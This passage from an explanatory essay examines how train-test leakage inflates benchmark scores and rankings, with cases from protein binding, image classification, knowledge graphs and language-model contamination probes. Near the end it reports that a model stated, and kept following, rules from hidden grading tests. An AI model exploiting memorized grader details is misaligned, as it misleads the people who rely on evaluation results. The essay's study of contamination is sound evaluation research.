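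The other 141 complexes show the opposite change. Graber and colleagues' figures imply their error, because squared errors average across complexes:

285 · 1.223² ≈ 144 · 1.483² + 141 · e², so e ≈ 0.88

| GEMS trained on | All 285 complexes | 144 independent complexes | Other 141, calculated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original data | 1.223 | 1.483 | 0.88 |
| CleanSplit | 1.308 | 1.367 | 1.24 |

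The calculated errors are approximate because the reported ones are averages over five trained models. They suggest that filtering made GEMS much worse on complexes it could previously match to training examples and somewhat better on the rest. These changes partly offset each other in the overall error, which rose from 1.223 to 1.308. By the same arithmetic, a user should expect lower error from the version trained on the original data if more than about 30% of their complexes have such a match, and from the CleanSplit version otherwise.

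Graber and colleagues attribute the improvement to removing redundant training complexes. They suggest that a model can lower its training error by fitting large groups of similar complexes, and then learns less about what determines binding. They found that removing the redundancy consistently lowered test error, even though it left less training data.

GEMS's own clean score needs more caution. The model scored much worse when first trained on CleanSplit. Graber and colleagues then substantially redesigned it and added features from language models trained on proteins and molecules, after which it became competitive. They chose the final version by its validation score, but they had redesigned the model because of a poor benchmark score. The benchmark was therefore partly development data for GEMS, while Pafnucy and GenScore had designs and settings from before the filtering, so GEMS's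 lead over them may be too large.

### Separating proteins more strictly

CleanSplit can leave a test protein in the training data with a different ligand. *Leak Proof PDBBind* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2023) is stricter about proteins, limiting sequence similarity between test and training proteins to 50%. It allows up to 99% similarity between ligands, because similar ligands can bind differently to different proteins.

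They retrained four scoring methods on the new training set and compared them with the original versions on two tests. The first, the new test set, includes complexes that the original versions had trained on. The second, BDB2020+, has 115 complexes from after 2020, which they also filtered for similarity. The table gives errors in kcal/mol, a unit of binding energy.

| Method | New test set, original version | New test set, retrained | BDB2020+, original version | BDB2020+, retrained |
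| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoDock Vina | 2.85 | 2.56 | 3.31 | 2.10 |
| IGN | 1.82 | 2.16 | 1.62 | 1.38 |
| RF-Score | 1.89 | 2.10 | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| DeepDTA | 1.34 | 2.29 | 1.98 | 1.72 |

Retraining seems to have made the three machine-learning methods worse on the new test set, but it improved all of them on the independent complexes in BDB2020+. The original DeepDTA had by far the lowest error on the new test set, which included examples it had been trained on, but it did worse than the original IGN and RF-Score on BDB2020+.

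Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to the new split, which they think made the training data more diverse. But they also removed poor structures and unusual ligands before retraining. AutoDock Vina improved the most on BDB2020+, even though it has only six adjustable parameters and so can hardly memorize anything. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from cleaner or more suitable data.

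*Generalization Beyond Benchmarks* (December 2025), a follow-up that Graber co-wrote, tests models on proteins unlike any in training. For each of seven CASF-2016 proteins, the researchers held out every complex with a similar binding pocket (207 to 2,714 per protein) and trained on the rest. They measured the correlation between predicted and actual binding strength.

| Test of GEMS | Correlation |
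| --- | --- |
| CASF-2016, trained on CleanSplit | 0.815 |
| Only the independent CASF-2016 complexes, trained on CleanSplit | 0.828 |
| Seven held-out protein groups, average | 0.470 |
| The same groups, after further training on 25 complexes from each | 0.537 |

Holding out whole protein groups lowered GEMS's score sharply, even though CleanSplit had already removed the close matches. Its individual scores ranged from 0.236 to 0.717. GenScore did better than GEMS on the protein where GEMS did worst, but scored only 0.047 on another. Models trained without the held-out proteins still did well on CASF-2016, so the smaller training set isn't the main reason for the low scores.

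Part of the fall may come from using correlation as the measure, because correlation depends on how widely the binding strengths vary. They may vary less within one protein group than across the 57 proteins in CASF-2016. GEMS's error of 1.274 and correlation of 0.815 on that benchmark imply a standard deviation of about 2.2 pK units. With the same error on a group whose standard deviation was 1.5, the correlation would be about 0.53. Li and colleagues saw a similar effect on BDB2020+, where the range of strengths was narrower, errors were lower, and most correlations were lower too.

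### Whether any split gives the true score

A model's expected error depends on the cases it is used on, so no single split can give its true score for every use. A chemist with a new protein and no measurements should expect GEMS to do about as well as it did on the held-out groups. A chemist who has measured 25 complexes can expect somewhat better results on average, and one testing new ligands on a well-studied protein may get better results still.

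Such familiar proteins are common in practice. Li and colleagues point out that chemists keep developing drugs for popular targets and trying existing drugs on new proteins, so recent complexes often contain a protein or ligand from older data. They say this is one reason splitting by date doesn't prevent leakage. But it also means their own test may be too hard to represent many drug projects, which do involve proteins from the training data.

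The split also affects which designs developers keep. *HonestAffinity* (Wei, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a model with and without features from a protein language model. The features raised the tested model's correlation by 0.034 on CASF-2016 but lowered it by 0.024 to 0.064 on three versions of Li and colleagues' test set. Wei and colleagues suggest that the features help the model distinguish members of protein families it trained on but can mislead it about unfamiliar families. Similar features helped GEMS when it was trained on CleanSplit. This fits the explanation, because CleanSplit keeps many of the test proteins' relatives, but the two models also differ in other ways.

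Wei and colleagues recommend reporting results on both familiar and leak-proof splits and choosing the one that suits the intended use. Separate scores also let readers apply their own repeat rate, as with VulRepair. For proteins, where similarity is a matter of degree, researchers would need to report error at several levels of similarity to the training data.

An original score may not be accurate for any user. If the copies came from merging two overlapping collections, the repeat rate in the test is a result of the merger, and a user's cases would repeat at that rate only by coincidence. According to Allamanis, observing a tool in use is the most accurate way to find out how it performs for its users, but researchers can rarely do so.

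## Whether rankings and published conclusions survive

Most papers use a score to support a larger claim. They may claim that a model performs at a certain level, that it beats a rival, that the field has made progress, or that the model has a particular ability. A drop in the score after cleaning affects each claim differently.

| Claim | Example | If all models drop by the same number of points | If some models drop more than others |
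| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute level | The model repairs 44% of flawed functions | Too high for new cases | Too high for new cases, by a different amount for each model |
| Superiority | Model A beats model B | Stands | Reverses if A's drop exceeds B's by more than A's lead |
| Progress | Accuracy has risen 10 points in five years | Stands | The gain may grow, shrink or disappear |
| Ability | The model has learned what makes code unsafe | Stays open, because all the models may use the same shortcut | Weakens if the models credited with the ability drop most |

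Even when two models' scores drop equally, a claim about the ratio of their error rates can fail. If model A scores 90% and model B scores 80%, A makes half as many errors as B. If both lose 10 points, A still leads by 10 points but now makes two-thirds as many errors as B.

Claims about a model's ability need the most support. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that the conditions for estimating expected error also justify comparing models on the same task, but that broader conclusions need further assumptions. For instance, to treat ImageNet scores as progress in image classification, researchers must assume that the gains carry over to other image collections. A clean split doesn't justify such assumptions. Swelam and colleagues found that 52 of the UCR archive's 128 datasets don't pose a real prediction problem. One dataset comes from an experiment on detecting bleeding in pigs, but its task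 in the archive is to identify which of 52 pigs produced each recording.

### When deleting leaked items can reverse a ranking

For a score that averages over test items, A's lead over B on the original test is

S_A − S_B = p · (L_A − L_B) + (1 − p) · (C_A − C_B)

where p is the leaked share and L and C are each model's scores on the leaked and clean items. If B is better on the clean items, the last term is negative, so A's lead must be smaller than p. Deleting the leaked items therefore can't reverse a lead larger than the leaked share, though retraining the models might.

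In the mushroom benchmark, 30% of the test photographs leaked. The program that stores photographs and otherwise guesses scored 65%, which would beat a program that stores nothing and recognises 60% of all photographs. On the clean photographs alone, the ranking would reverse, because the first program would score 50% and the second 60%.

### Models that kept their order

Ghosh and colleagues ranked their twelve networks on SIPaKMeD, the cervical-cell benchmark, once with the data split by cell and once with it split by microscope field. Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.82, where 1 means the same order, so about 60 of the 66 pairs of networks kept their order and 6 reversed. Every network lost accuracy, but the losses ranged only from 0.66 to 1.44 points.

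On CRIC, the paper's other cervical-cell benchmark, the six networks lost 11.6 to 12.8 points, more than the gap between the best and worst networks. If one paper tested the worst network on the leaky split and another tested the best on the clean split, the worst would score higher. A stable ranking therefore helps only if all the scores come from the same split.

An earlier example is ciFAIR, a version of CIFAR with the leaked test images replaced. In 2019, Barz and Denzler trained six networks on the original training images and measured their error rates on both the original and the new test sets.

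| Network | CIFAR-10 | ciFAIR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ciFAIR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain-11 | 5.91% | 6.43% | 27.82% | 31.34% |
| ResNet-110 | 5.26% | 5.77% | 26.05% | 29.24% |
| WRN-28-10 | 3.89% | 4.25% | 18.95% | 21.48% |
| DenseNet-BC | 3.90% | 4.20% | 18.62% | 21.02% |
| ResNeXt-29 | 3.56% | 3.95% | 18.38% | 20.84% |
| PyramidNet-272 | 3.58% | 4.00% | 17.05% | 19.38% |

The ranking of the models on CIFAR-100 did not change. On CIFAR-10, only WRN and DenseNet swapped places, and their original scores had differed by a single image out of 10,000.

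Leakage had made the progress on CIFAR-100 look smaller. Even ResNet-110, one of the weaker networks, got only 2.9% of the leaked images wrong, so those images barely distinguished the networks. Replacing them with new images widened the gap between Plain-11 and PyramidNet from 10.8 to 12.0 points.

The replacement images seem harder than the rest of the CIFAR-10 test set, which probably explains some of the rise in error. ResNet-110 made 51 more errors on ciFAIR-10 than on the original test set, all of them on the roughly 325 replacement images. Its error rate on those images was therefore at least 16%, compared with about 5% on the images that stayed.

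Barz and Denzler also point out that all six networks were large enough to memorize the whole training set. Smaller networks that generalize just as well but memorize less may have gone unpublished because they scored too low on CIFAR, and re-ranking published models can't show whether this happened.

### The rebuilt ImageNet test set

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet instead of searching for duplicates, following the original procedures as closely as they could. They wanted to know whether a decade of tuning models against the same test sets had produced gains that applied only to those images.

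Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed. A straight line predicted the new ImageNet scores well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%

Better models lost less accuracy on the new test. The slope was above 1, so each point gained on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. On CIFAR-10, where the slope was 1.69, the best model lost 2.9 points and ResNet-110 lost 8.3. If the gains had come from tuning to the old test images, later and better models should have lost more.

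Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They measured each candidate image's selection frequency, the share of paid annotators who agreed that it showed the labelled object. They then built three ImageNet test sets from the same pool, all with correct labels. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test for the set meant to match the original's selection frequencies, and 2.1 points higher for the set with the most readily recognised images. The way images were selected, which papers rarely mention, therefore changed absolute scores by about 14 points.

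Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, explained why the matched set was harder. With only about ten annotators per image, some poor images got high selection frequencies by luck. They compare this to flipping fair coins ten times each and keeping those that always land heads. The kept coins match two-headed coins on those ten flips, but will almost certainly land tails at least once in the next ten.

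"Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication" measured the selection frequencies again with 40 annotators per image and found averages of 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After correction for this difference, 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, with a margin of 1.5 points. The slope of new accuracy against original accuracy fell from 1.13 to 1.01, so there was no longer clear evidence that better models lost less.

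*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) traces much of the drop to images that show several objects. ImageNet accepts only one label per image, but about 48% of the new images had more than one valid label, compared with 16% of the originals. Across 315 models, the drop ranged from 6 to 14 points under the usual scoring and from 0 to 11 when any valid label counted as correct.

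However, the labels for the two test sets came from separate relabelling projects. An earlier check of 1,000 images from each set found multiple valid labels in 34.4% of the new images and 30.0% of the old. If the people who relabelled the new images accepted labels more readily, that alone would shrink the drop. Anzaku and colleagues also found that some of the drop remained when they compared images with the same number of labels.

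The dispute is about the size and cause of the drop. The claim of progress holds either way, because a slope of 1.01 still means that gains on the old test carried over in full to the new one.

### How far the stability extends

The text from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems calls model rankings, rather than scores, the main scientific product of benchmarks. It cites as evidence ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images designed to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on ImageNot from scratch, they got the same ranking as on ImageNet. *Benchmark Transparency* (2024) also found that changing the make-up of the test data in two language benchmarks affected rankings less than scores.

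Rankings are less stable in other fields. *HARENA* (2026) compares 17 neural network designs on 29 datasets for recognising human activity from sensor data. Between pairs of individual datasets, the median rank correlation (τ) was only 0.21. In 5% of comparisons, τ was below −0.16, meaning the rankings were partly reversed.

One likely reason is that *HARENA* included only designs within 5 points of the best on at least one dataset, while the ImageNet models ranged from 21% to 83% accuracy. Large differences in accuracy persist through most changes to a test, but papers that claim a new record usually report small differences.

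### Reversed facts in FB15k and WN18

The classic case of a ranking that did not survive comes from knowledge graphs, which store facts as a subject, a relation and an object. Models learn from some of the facts and fill in the missing part of others. The benchmark FB15k contains facts about topics such as films and sport, and the benchmark WN18 contains relations between word meanings. Most of the models are embedding models, which represent each entity (a subject or object) and each relation by learned numbers.

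Many of the test facts are training facts in reverse. *A survey of embedding models of entities and relationships* (2017) gives an example where the test set includes the fact that "cat" is a narrower term for "feline", and the training set includes the fact that "feline" is a broader term for "cat". A search for identical facts would miss this pair, but anyone who knows that the two relations are opposites can infer the test fact from the training fact.

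*Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2017) introduced a program that relies only on reversed facts, to test how much they affected scores. The program finds pairs of inverse relations in the training data, looks for the reverse of each test fact, and guesses at random if there is none.

*Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (2020) reports that 70.3% of FB15k's test facts have their reverse in the training set. A simple rule-based program ranked the right answer first for 68.9% of test questions, compared with 73.8% for the best embedding model. A model that answered every reversed fact correctly would need to get only 12% of the others right to score 73.8%. On WN18, a similar program scored 96.4%, higher than all the embedding models.

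Toutanova and Chen had already built a cleaned version, FB15k-237, in 2015 by leaving out the reversed relations. The table shows how often three embedding models ranked the right answer first, according to *Knowledge Graph Embedding with Entity Neighbors and Deep Memory Network* (2018).

| Model | FB15k | FB15k-237 | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TransE | 24.8% | 16.6% | 8.2 points |
| DistMult | 54.6% | 15.5% | 39.1 points |
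| ComplEx | 59.9% | 15.8% | 44.1 points |

ComplEx led TransE by 35 points on FB15k and trailed it slightly on FB15k-237. The cleaned version, FB15k-237, also has little more than half as many training facts, so the reversed facts may not explain all of each drop. But the changes were the same for all three models, and most of ComplEx's lead probably came from using reversed facts better. These results are for particular settings, so better tuning might separate the models again.

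The repaired benchmarks also have faults. *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (2020) notes that the test set of WN18RR, the cleaned version of WN18, includes 212 entities that never occur in training, which makes about 6.7% of its test facts impossible to predict.

### Testing a claim of ability

A rule that only looks up reversed facts can't reason about films or word meanings, so its score on the original benchmark shows how high a program can score without that ability. A model that only matches this score gives no evidence of such reasoning. Its developers need other evidence for their claim, although the match doesn't prove that the model uses the same shortcut.

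The same program helps check the cleaned benchmark, since its score should fall sharply if the shortcut is gone. It can also screen uncleaned benchmarks. For example, it does poorly on YAGO3-10, another knowledge graph, which suggests that this benchmark doesn't have the same leak.

A lookup detects only the kind of leak it exploits, so a low lookup score doesn't prove that a benchmark is clean. A high lookup score after cleaning could mean that the search missed copies, or only that similar cases have similar answers, as molecules often do in the binding-affinity data. In either case, a model's margin over the lookup is better evidence of ability than its score alone.

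Pictures showing which parts of an image most influence a network's answer are a less reliable check. Ghosh and colleagues made such pictures with Grad-CAM. The networks placed about 21.8% of the weight outside the cell whether or not the training data included siblings of the test cells. Someone inspecting the pictures would have found nothing wrong, even though the siblings had raised accuracy by 1.7 points.

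### Thirty-three caption-scoring programs

Zhang and colleagues re-ranked 33 programs that score image captions. They ranked a program on a test set only if its training data contained none of that set's examples, and retrained programs without those examples when necessary.

The comparison also included zero-shot judges, which are general vision-language models that rate captions from 0 to 9 without having trained on human ratings of captions. On the Polaris and Spica tests, three of these judges that were also given human-written reference captions took the top places.

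Pearl shows how much duplicates can change a ranking. It came twelfth on the Polaris test after the duplicates were removed from its training data, but with the published data, which contain most of that test, it would almost certainly have come first. Removing the duplicates lowered its score by only 3.7 points, but many of the programs had similar scores.

Ridge regression, which fits a simple weighted sum, came fourth on all three recent tests, ahead of Pearl, DENEB and Polos. Some of these leads were too small to be certain, and ridge regression used a newer image encoder than Polos did. When Zhang and colleagues gave it the same features as Polos, the two were about equal on these tests, so the elaborate network in Polos added little there beyond a weighted sum of the same features. This finding doesn't depend on leakage, because nobody had included such a simple baseline before.

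The re-ranking also raised doubts about what the tests measure. Zhang and colleagues showed that Kendall's τ is the sum of two parts:

τ = w₁ · (2 · AUC − 1) + w₂ · τ_above

AUC is the probability that a program gives a random caption with a better human rating a higher score than a random caption with the lowest rating. τ_above measures how well the program orders the better-rated captions among themselves. The weights w₁ and w₂ depend only on the mix of human ratings in the test.

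On Polaris, w₁ is about 0.45 and the leading programs have an AUC near 0.96. Spotting the worst captions therefore contributes about 41 points (0.45 × 0.92 × 100) of a total near 60 on the 100-point scale. This part of the task is easy, because comparing a caption with the reference captions, without looking at the image, separates most of the worst captions from the rest. A high τ on Polaris is thus weak evidence that a program can tell a good caption from a slightly better one.

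The order of the three learned programs is clearer on older benchmarks that share almost no examples with their training data. Pearl beat DENEB and DENEB beat Polos on those benchmarks, and eight of the nine differences were statistically significant, compared with only one of nine on the recent tests.

Despite these changes, Zhang and colleagues don't dispute the main results of the papers that introduced Polos, DENEB, Pearl and Rigel. Each paper's own program was trained on at most 0.1% of any test set the paper reported. But the DENEB, Pearl and Rigel papers compared their programs with Polos on the Nebula test, a quarter of which is in Polos's training data. Training on those examples raised the Polos network's score by about 1.7 points, so the three papers may have understated their programs' leads over Polos.

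### What a drop says about the researchers

A drop in score doesn't show why the original researchers missed the duplicates. Some ran sound experiments on a flawed dataset. For example, a researcher who trained a network on CIFAR-10 in 2015 using the official split was following normal practice. They correctly reported the accuracy they measured, though it overstated how well the network would classify new images.

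Researchers could have avoided other errors with information they had. When file names identified the source of each image, reading the documentation carefully could have prevented the mistake of splitting the images at random. How serious such an error is depends partly on standard practice at the time and on how hard the duplicates were to find. A search for identical rows takes minutes, but finding the reversed facts in FB15k required thinking about what the relations meant.

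An accusation of misconduct is a claim about what researchers knew or intended, such as that they hid a known overlap or reported a score that no experiment produced. The size of the drop is no evidence of misconduct, because copies of test examples in the training data affect a score the same way whether or not anyone knew about them. Reproducing the published score on the original split is some evidence against fabrication, since it shows that the described method gives roughly that result.

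If the experiments support it, one can fairly write that a published score overstates performance on new cases. Writing that the researchers inflated their results suggests intent, which would need other evidence, such as messages or records from the time.

### Correcting the record

In *A cautionary tale about properly vetting datasets used in supervised learning*, Huckvale and Moseley (2024) corrected results on predicting which metabolic pathways a compound belongs to. They found that 1,719 of the dataset's 6,648 entries (26%) were surplus copies, but the leaked share was higher because 2,535 entries had at least one copy elsewhere in the data. The original researchers tested on each tenth of the data after training on the rest, so a duplicated entry had a copy in the training set at least 90% of the time. This implies that at least a third of the test entries leaked.

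MLGL-MP, the most recent of the affected models, had a published F1 of 94.7%. Retraining it 100 times on the original data gave an F1 of 94.3%, and doing the same on the cleaned data gave 82.2%.

Leakage may not explain all of this 12-point drop. Compounds in several pathways were much more likely to have copies, so removing the copies made every pathway rarer in the data. Carbohydrate metabolism, for example, fell from 16.9% of entries to 7.5%, which could lower F1 even without leakage. The training set also shrank by a quarter.

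Huckvale and Moseley conclude that the results of two earlier papers on the same data are also inflated, probably by a similar amount. That is plausible, but they didn't retrain those models, and models differ in how much they gain from copies. The three papers reported F1 scores of 92.1%, 93.1% and 94.7%. The differences between these scores are so small compared with the drop that the order on clean data is unknown.

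The code for MLGL-MP had a separate, avoidable error. It scored the model on the test set after each of 200 passes over the training data and reported the best result. Huckvale and Moseley kept this procedure for both versions of the data to make the scores comparable, so even 82.2% is probably too high.

Huckvale and Moseley also credit the researchers who shared their data and code, which made it possible to find the duplicates. One affected paper was published with neither, and they could link it to the flawed dataset only by its description and number of entries. Researchers who share their work are thus more likely to have their errors found, so treating every corrected error as a disgrace would discourage sharing.

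Deleting the copies was not enough to make the old dataset a good benchmark, because nobody had published the steps used to create it. Huckvale and Moseley recommend a newer dataset of 5,683 compounds with a documented construction method.

A correction can also be useful when no one retrains a model. Pawłowska, Karwat and Żołek (2023) examined a popular dataset of 780 breast ultrasound images in a *Letter to the Editor* of the journal that had published it. They found that 155 images were copies of others and eight lesions appeared as both benign and malignant. Another 70 images showed the armpit instead of the breast. Measurement marks appeared on 127 images, none in the normal class, so a model could use the marks to detect that an image contains a lesion.

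The letter came with a list of the affected files, so others can remove them without repeating the search. At most 529 images remain after this cleaning, or 399 if those with text or marks are also removed. By April 2023, the dataset had 298 citations. Pawłowska and colleagues asked researchers who had used it to check their results, but couldn't estimate how much the errors had affected those results, because that depends on how each group had divided the images and which ones it had already removed.

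## Language models whose training data cannot be divided again

Researchers can rarely carry out the full procedure on a language model, because few developers release their training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026) introduces six models and their data, but most groups couldn't afford to retrain them, since four of the six were trained on about 22 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) each.

Developers can clean a corpus before training, usually by searching it for n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that also occur in test items. This search flags some harmless text. For the Arabic model *Jais 3* (2026), it matched verses of the Quran and stock instructions that appear both in benchmarks and all over the web, and one such item matched 11,485 documents. The search also misses real leaks. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) points out that a translated test question can escape a text search and still inflate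 scores. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a more thorough filter, which compares embeddings as well as n-grams and has another language model judge the suspicious pairs. People without access to the corpus can't check how well these filters worked.

That leaves four substitutes for re-splitting, each of which depends on an assumption.

| Substitute | What researchers need | What they must assume |
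| --- | --- | --- |
| Score only the clean test items | A list of the leaked items | The list is complete, and the clean items are as hard as the leaked ones |
| Give leaked items zero credit | A list of the leaked items | The model would have failed all of them without the leak |
| Write a fresh or modified test | New items | They are as hard as the old ones |
| Clean a corpus and retrain a smaller model | An open corpus and some computing power | Leakage affects the small model about as much as the large one |

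### GPT-3 and clean-subset scoring

The developers of GPT-3, an early large language model, used the first substitute in 2020. They had tried to remove benchmark text from the training data, but a bug left some of it in. Retraining the model would have cost too much, so they flagged every test item that shared a run of roughly 13 words with the training data and compared the model's score on the full test with its score on the unflagged items.

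Most scores hardly changed. On PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning, the developers flagged 29% of the items, and accuracy was 3 points lower on the rest. A model 25 times smaller showed a similar fall. Because the smaller model had much less capacity to memorize, the developers suspected that the flagged items were easier. The smaller model's scores gave a rough measure of difficulty, though small models can memorize too.

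A test item can share a run of words with the training data without its answer being leaked. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, searched a sample of the web corpus FineWeb-Edu and found matches for 11.25% of the items in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. BoolQ supplies the passage with the question anyway, so a match on the passage alone doesn't help a model answer, and deleting such items changes the test without removing any leakage.

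### Getting a model to recite the test

Without the corpus, researchers have to infer from the model's behaviour which items leaked. Researchers using older methods check whether the model's loss on the test is unusually low, or whether it can complete a question when given half of it. Neither check is conclusive, because a model can have low loss without having memorized the test, and half a question may contain enough clues to guess the other half.

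*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) describes a stricter test. It examines four base models, which are language models that have been pretrained but not trained further to act as assistants. Each model gets a few solved examples and one test question, as in an ordinary evaluation, but the program lets it keep writing after its answer instead of stopping it there. Some models went on to produce other questions from the same test set, with the correct answers, although none of these had been in the input.

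An item counts as leaked only if the model reproduces the complete question, any answer options and the reference answer within one generated item. Differences in capitalization and spacing don't matter, but a paraphrase doesn't count. In one case, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base solved a problem from HumanEval, a set of short Python programming tasks, and then wrote out the next four problems in order, including the misspelling "examble" from the original.

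The table lists the share of each test set that counts as leaked under this rule. GSM8K contains school-level maths problems, OpenBookQA contains elementary science questions, and GPQA-Main contains graduate-level science questions.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Hy3-preview-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
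| OpenBookQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| WinoGrande | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |

WinoGrande is an exception because its sentences come in pairs that differ by one word and have opposite answers, so a model given one sentence can write the other without having trained on it. All four models appeared to leak about the same share of examples, including the two with few matches on other benchmarks.

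For the other benchmarks, such exact copies are hard to explain unless the text was in the training data. ERNIE also reproduced questions in their original order, which suggests that it was trained on the test file or a copy of it. A web crawl could have collected either one unintentionally.

A model that doesn't recite an item may still have trained on it. The probe also allowed only short outputs on some benchmarks. On MBPP, another set of Python tasks, the models could write at most 256 tokens.

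### Zero credit for leaked items

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* then recalculates each score, counting every leaked item as wrong but keeping it in the total. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks falls from 85.17 to 68.55, which moves it from first to last of the four models.

This looks like proof that ERNIE's lead came from memorization, but the measure can't show that. With p again as the leaked share of the test, and L and C as the model's scores on the leaked and clean items, the zero-credit score is

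Z = (1 − p) · C

Suppose a fraction p of the test items leaked, and a model scores L on those items and C on the rest. Giving zero credit for the leaked items lowers the model's score by p · L, while deleting them lowers it by only p · (L − C). Under zero credit, a model that can solve every problem without help still loses p, and it scores zero if the whole test leaked.

ERNIE solved all 164 HumanEval problems, but 158 of them had leaked. Its zero-credit score, which counts leaked problems as wrong, is 3.66%, or 6 out of 164, so it solved all six problems that remained. The 96-point drop therefore measures how much of the test leaked and gives no evidence about how much ability the model lacks. Solving six problems is also weak evidence of ability, since a model that solves 61% of such problems would get all six right about 5% of the time.

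Dividing the zero-credit score by the unleaked share gives ERNIE's score on the unleaked items of each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Original score | Zero-credit score | Score on unleaked items | Score on leaked items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval | 100% | 3.66% | 100% (6 of 6) | 100% |
| OpenBookQA | 98.60% | 14.20% | 97% (71 of 73) | 99% |
| GSM8K | 91.21% | 17.21% | about 86% | about 92% |
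| GPQA-Main | 59.15% | 32.81% | 50% (147 of 293) | 76% |

On GSM8K, giving leaked problems zero credit lowers the score by 74 points, to 17.21%. Since 19.9% of the problems didn't leak, accuracy on those alone is about 86%, so deleting the leaked problems would lower the score by about 5 points. Some of the remaining problems may have leaked without the probe detecting it, so even 86% could be too high.

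GPQA-Main is the only benchmark in the table where leakage seems to have mattered a lot. ERNIE led the other models by at least 8 points on the full test, but its 50% on the unleaked questions is about what they scored on the whole test (47.5% to 50.9%). The leaked questions might just be easier, though. Scoring the other three models on those 155 questions would show whether they are, because none of those models recited any.

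Across all 20 benchmarks, the same calculation leaves the order of the models as it was:

| Model | Original average | Zero-credit average | Average on unleaked items, calculated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.17 | 68.55 | about 84 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.01 | 75.03 | about 80 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.86 | 78.55 | about 80 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 77.95 | 76.48 | about 78 |

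ERNIE scored 92.6% on MBPP while the other models scored 72% to 77%, and it still gets about 92% when the detected leaks are left out. Either ERNIE is much better at these tasks or the probe missed many leaked ones, so the result doesn't establish that it deserves first place. ERNIE reproduced the question for 25.4% of MBPP items but the complete item for only 9.2%.

HumanEval+ shows how much the matching rule matters. It has the same questions as HumanEval, with more thorough tests and, for many problems, different reference solutions. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the questions, but only 6.1% counted as leaked because the solutions had to match too. If reproducing the question alone counted as leakage, ERNIE's zero-credit average would be 60.93 instead of 68.55.

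The zero-credit average also includes WinoGrande, even though *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* doesn't treat WinoGrande's matches as evidence of leakage. WinoGrande alone accounts for over a third of DeepSeek's and Hy3's small losses.

Zero credit is most useful as a lower bound. If the list of leaked items is complete, the model's score without the leak would probably be between the zero-credit score and the original one. For ERNIE, that range is almost 17 points wide and includes the scores of all three rivals. For DeepSeek it is 1.5 points wide, so the detected leaks can't have contributed much to its score.

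### Fresh and modified tests

Testing a model on newly written problems does not require a list of leaked items. The best-known early example for language models is GSM1k, a set of school maths problems that Zhang, Da and colleagues wrote in 2024 to resemble GSM8K. They checked that people solved both sets about equally often and that the solutions took similar numbers of steps. Without such checks, a lower score could just mean that the new problems are harder, as happened with the rebuilt ImageNet test set. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

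Researchers can also modify existing tasks. DeepSWE is a benchmark for AI agents that write software. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, its creators wrote all 113 tasks from scratch to limit contamination. MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo released in October 2026, changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 of these tasks, for instance by demanding lowercase file names. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a rerun of the comparison with two models:

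| Model | Original tasks | Modified tasks | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* suggests that the models may have overfitted to the familiar tasks. However, the modified tasks have an extra requirement, which gives models another way to fail, so the drop alone doesn't show overfitting. If DeepSeek solved the underlying tasks as often as before and met the new requirement 82% of the time, its score would fall from 75.8% to about 62% without any memorization. Kimi's drop would need a rate of 81%. We would expect such similar rates if the new tasks were harder for every model, although they could also mean that both models were equally familiar with the old tasks.

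Testing models that finished training before DeepSWE came out would help separate the two explanations. These models can't have memorized the original tasks, so any drop in their scores would measure the added difficulty.

A modified task is more informative if a model that relies on memory will make a particular mistake on it. Terminal-Bench is a benchmark of computer tasks that a program grades with hidden tests. In a technical report of November 2026, Schaeffer and Räuker found that Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules from these hidden tests, as if they were part of its instructions, in 23.3% of its attempts. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When they edited a task to contradict such a rule, the newer model kept following the original rule, which extra difficulty can't easily explain.

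The rerun in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found that Kimi K3.1 Pro may have recalled rules from the hidden tests on 9 of 63 tasks, and Kimi K3 on 1 of 63. One of the less convincing cases is a task that asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. The model listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, but music textbooks give standard ranges for choral voices, so it may have produced them without having seen the test.

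### Semantic duplicates and gains on other questions

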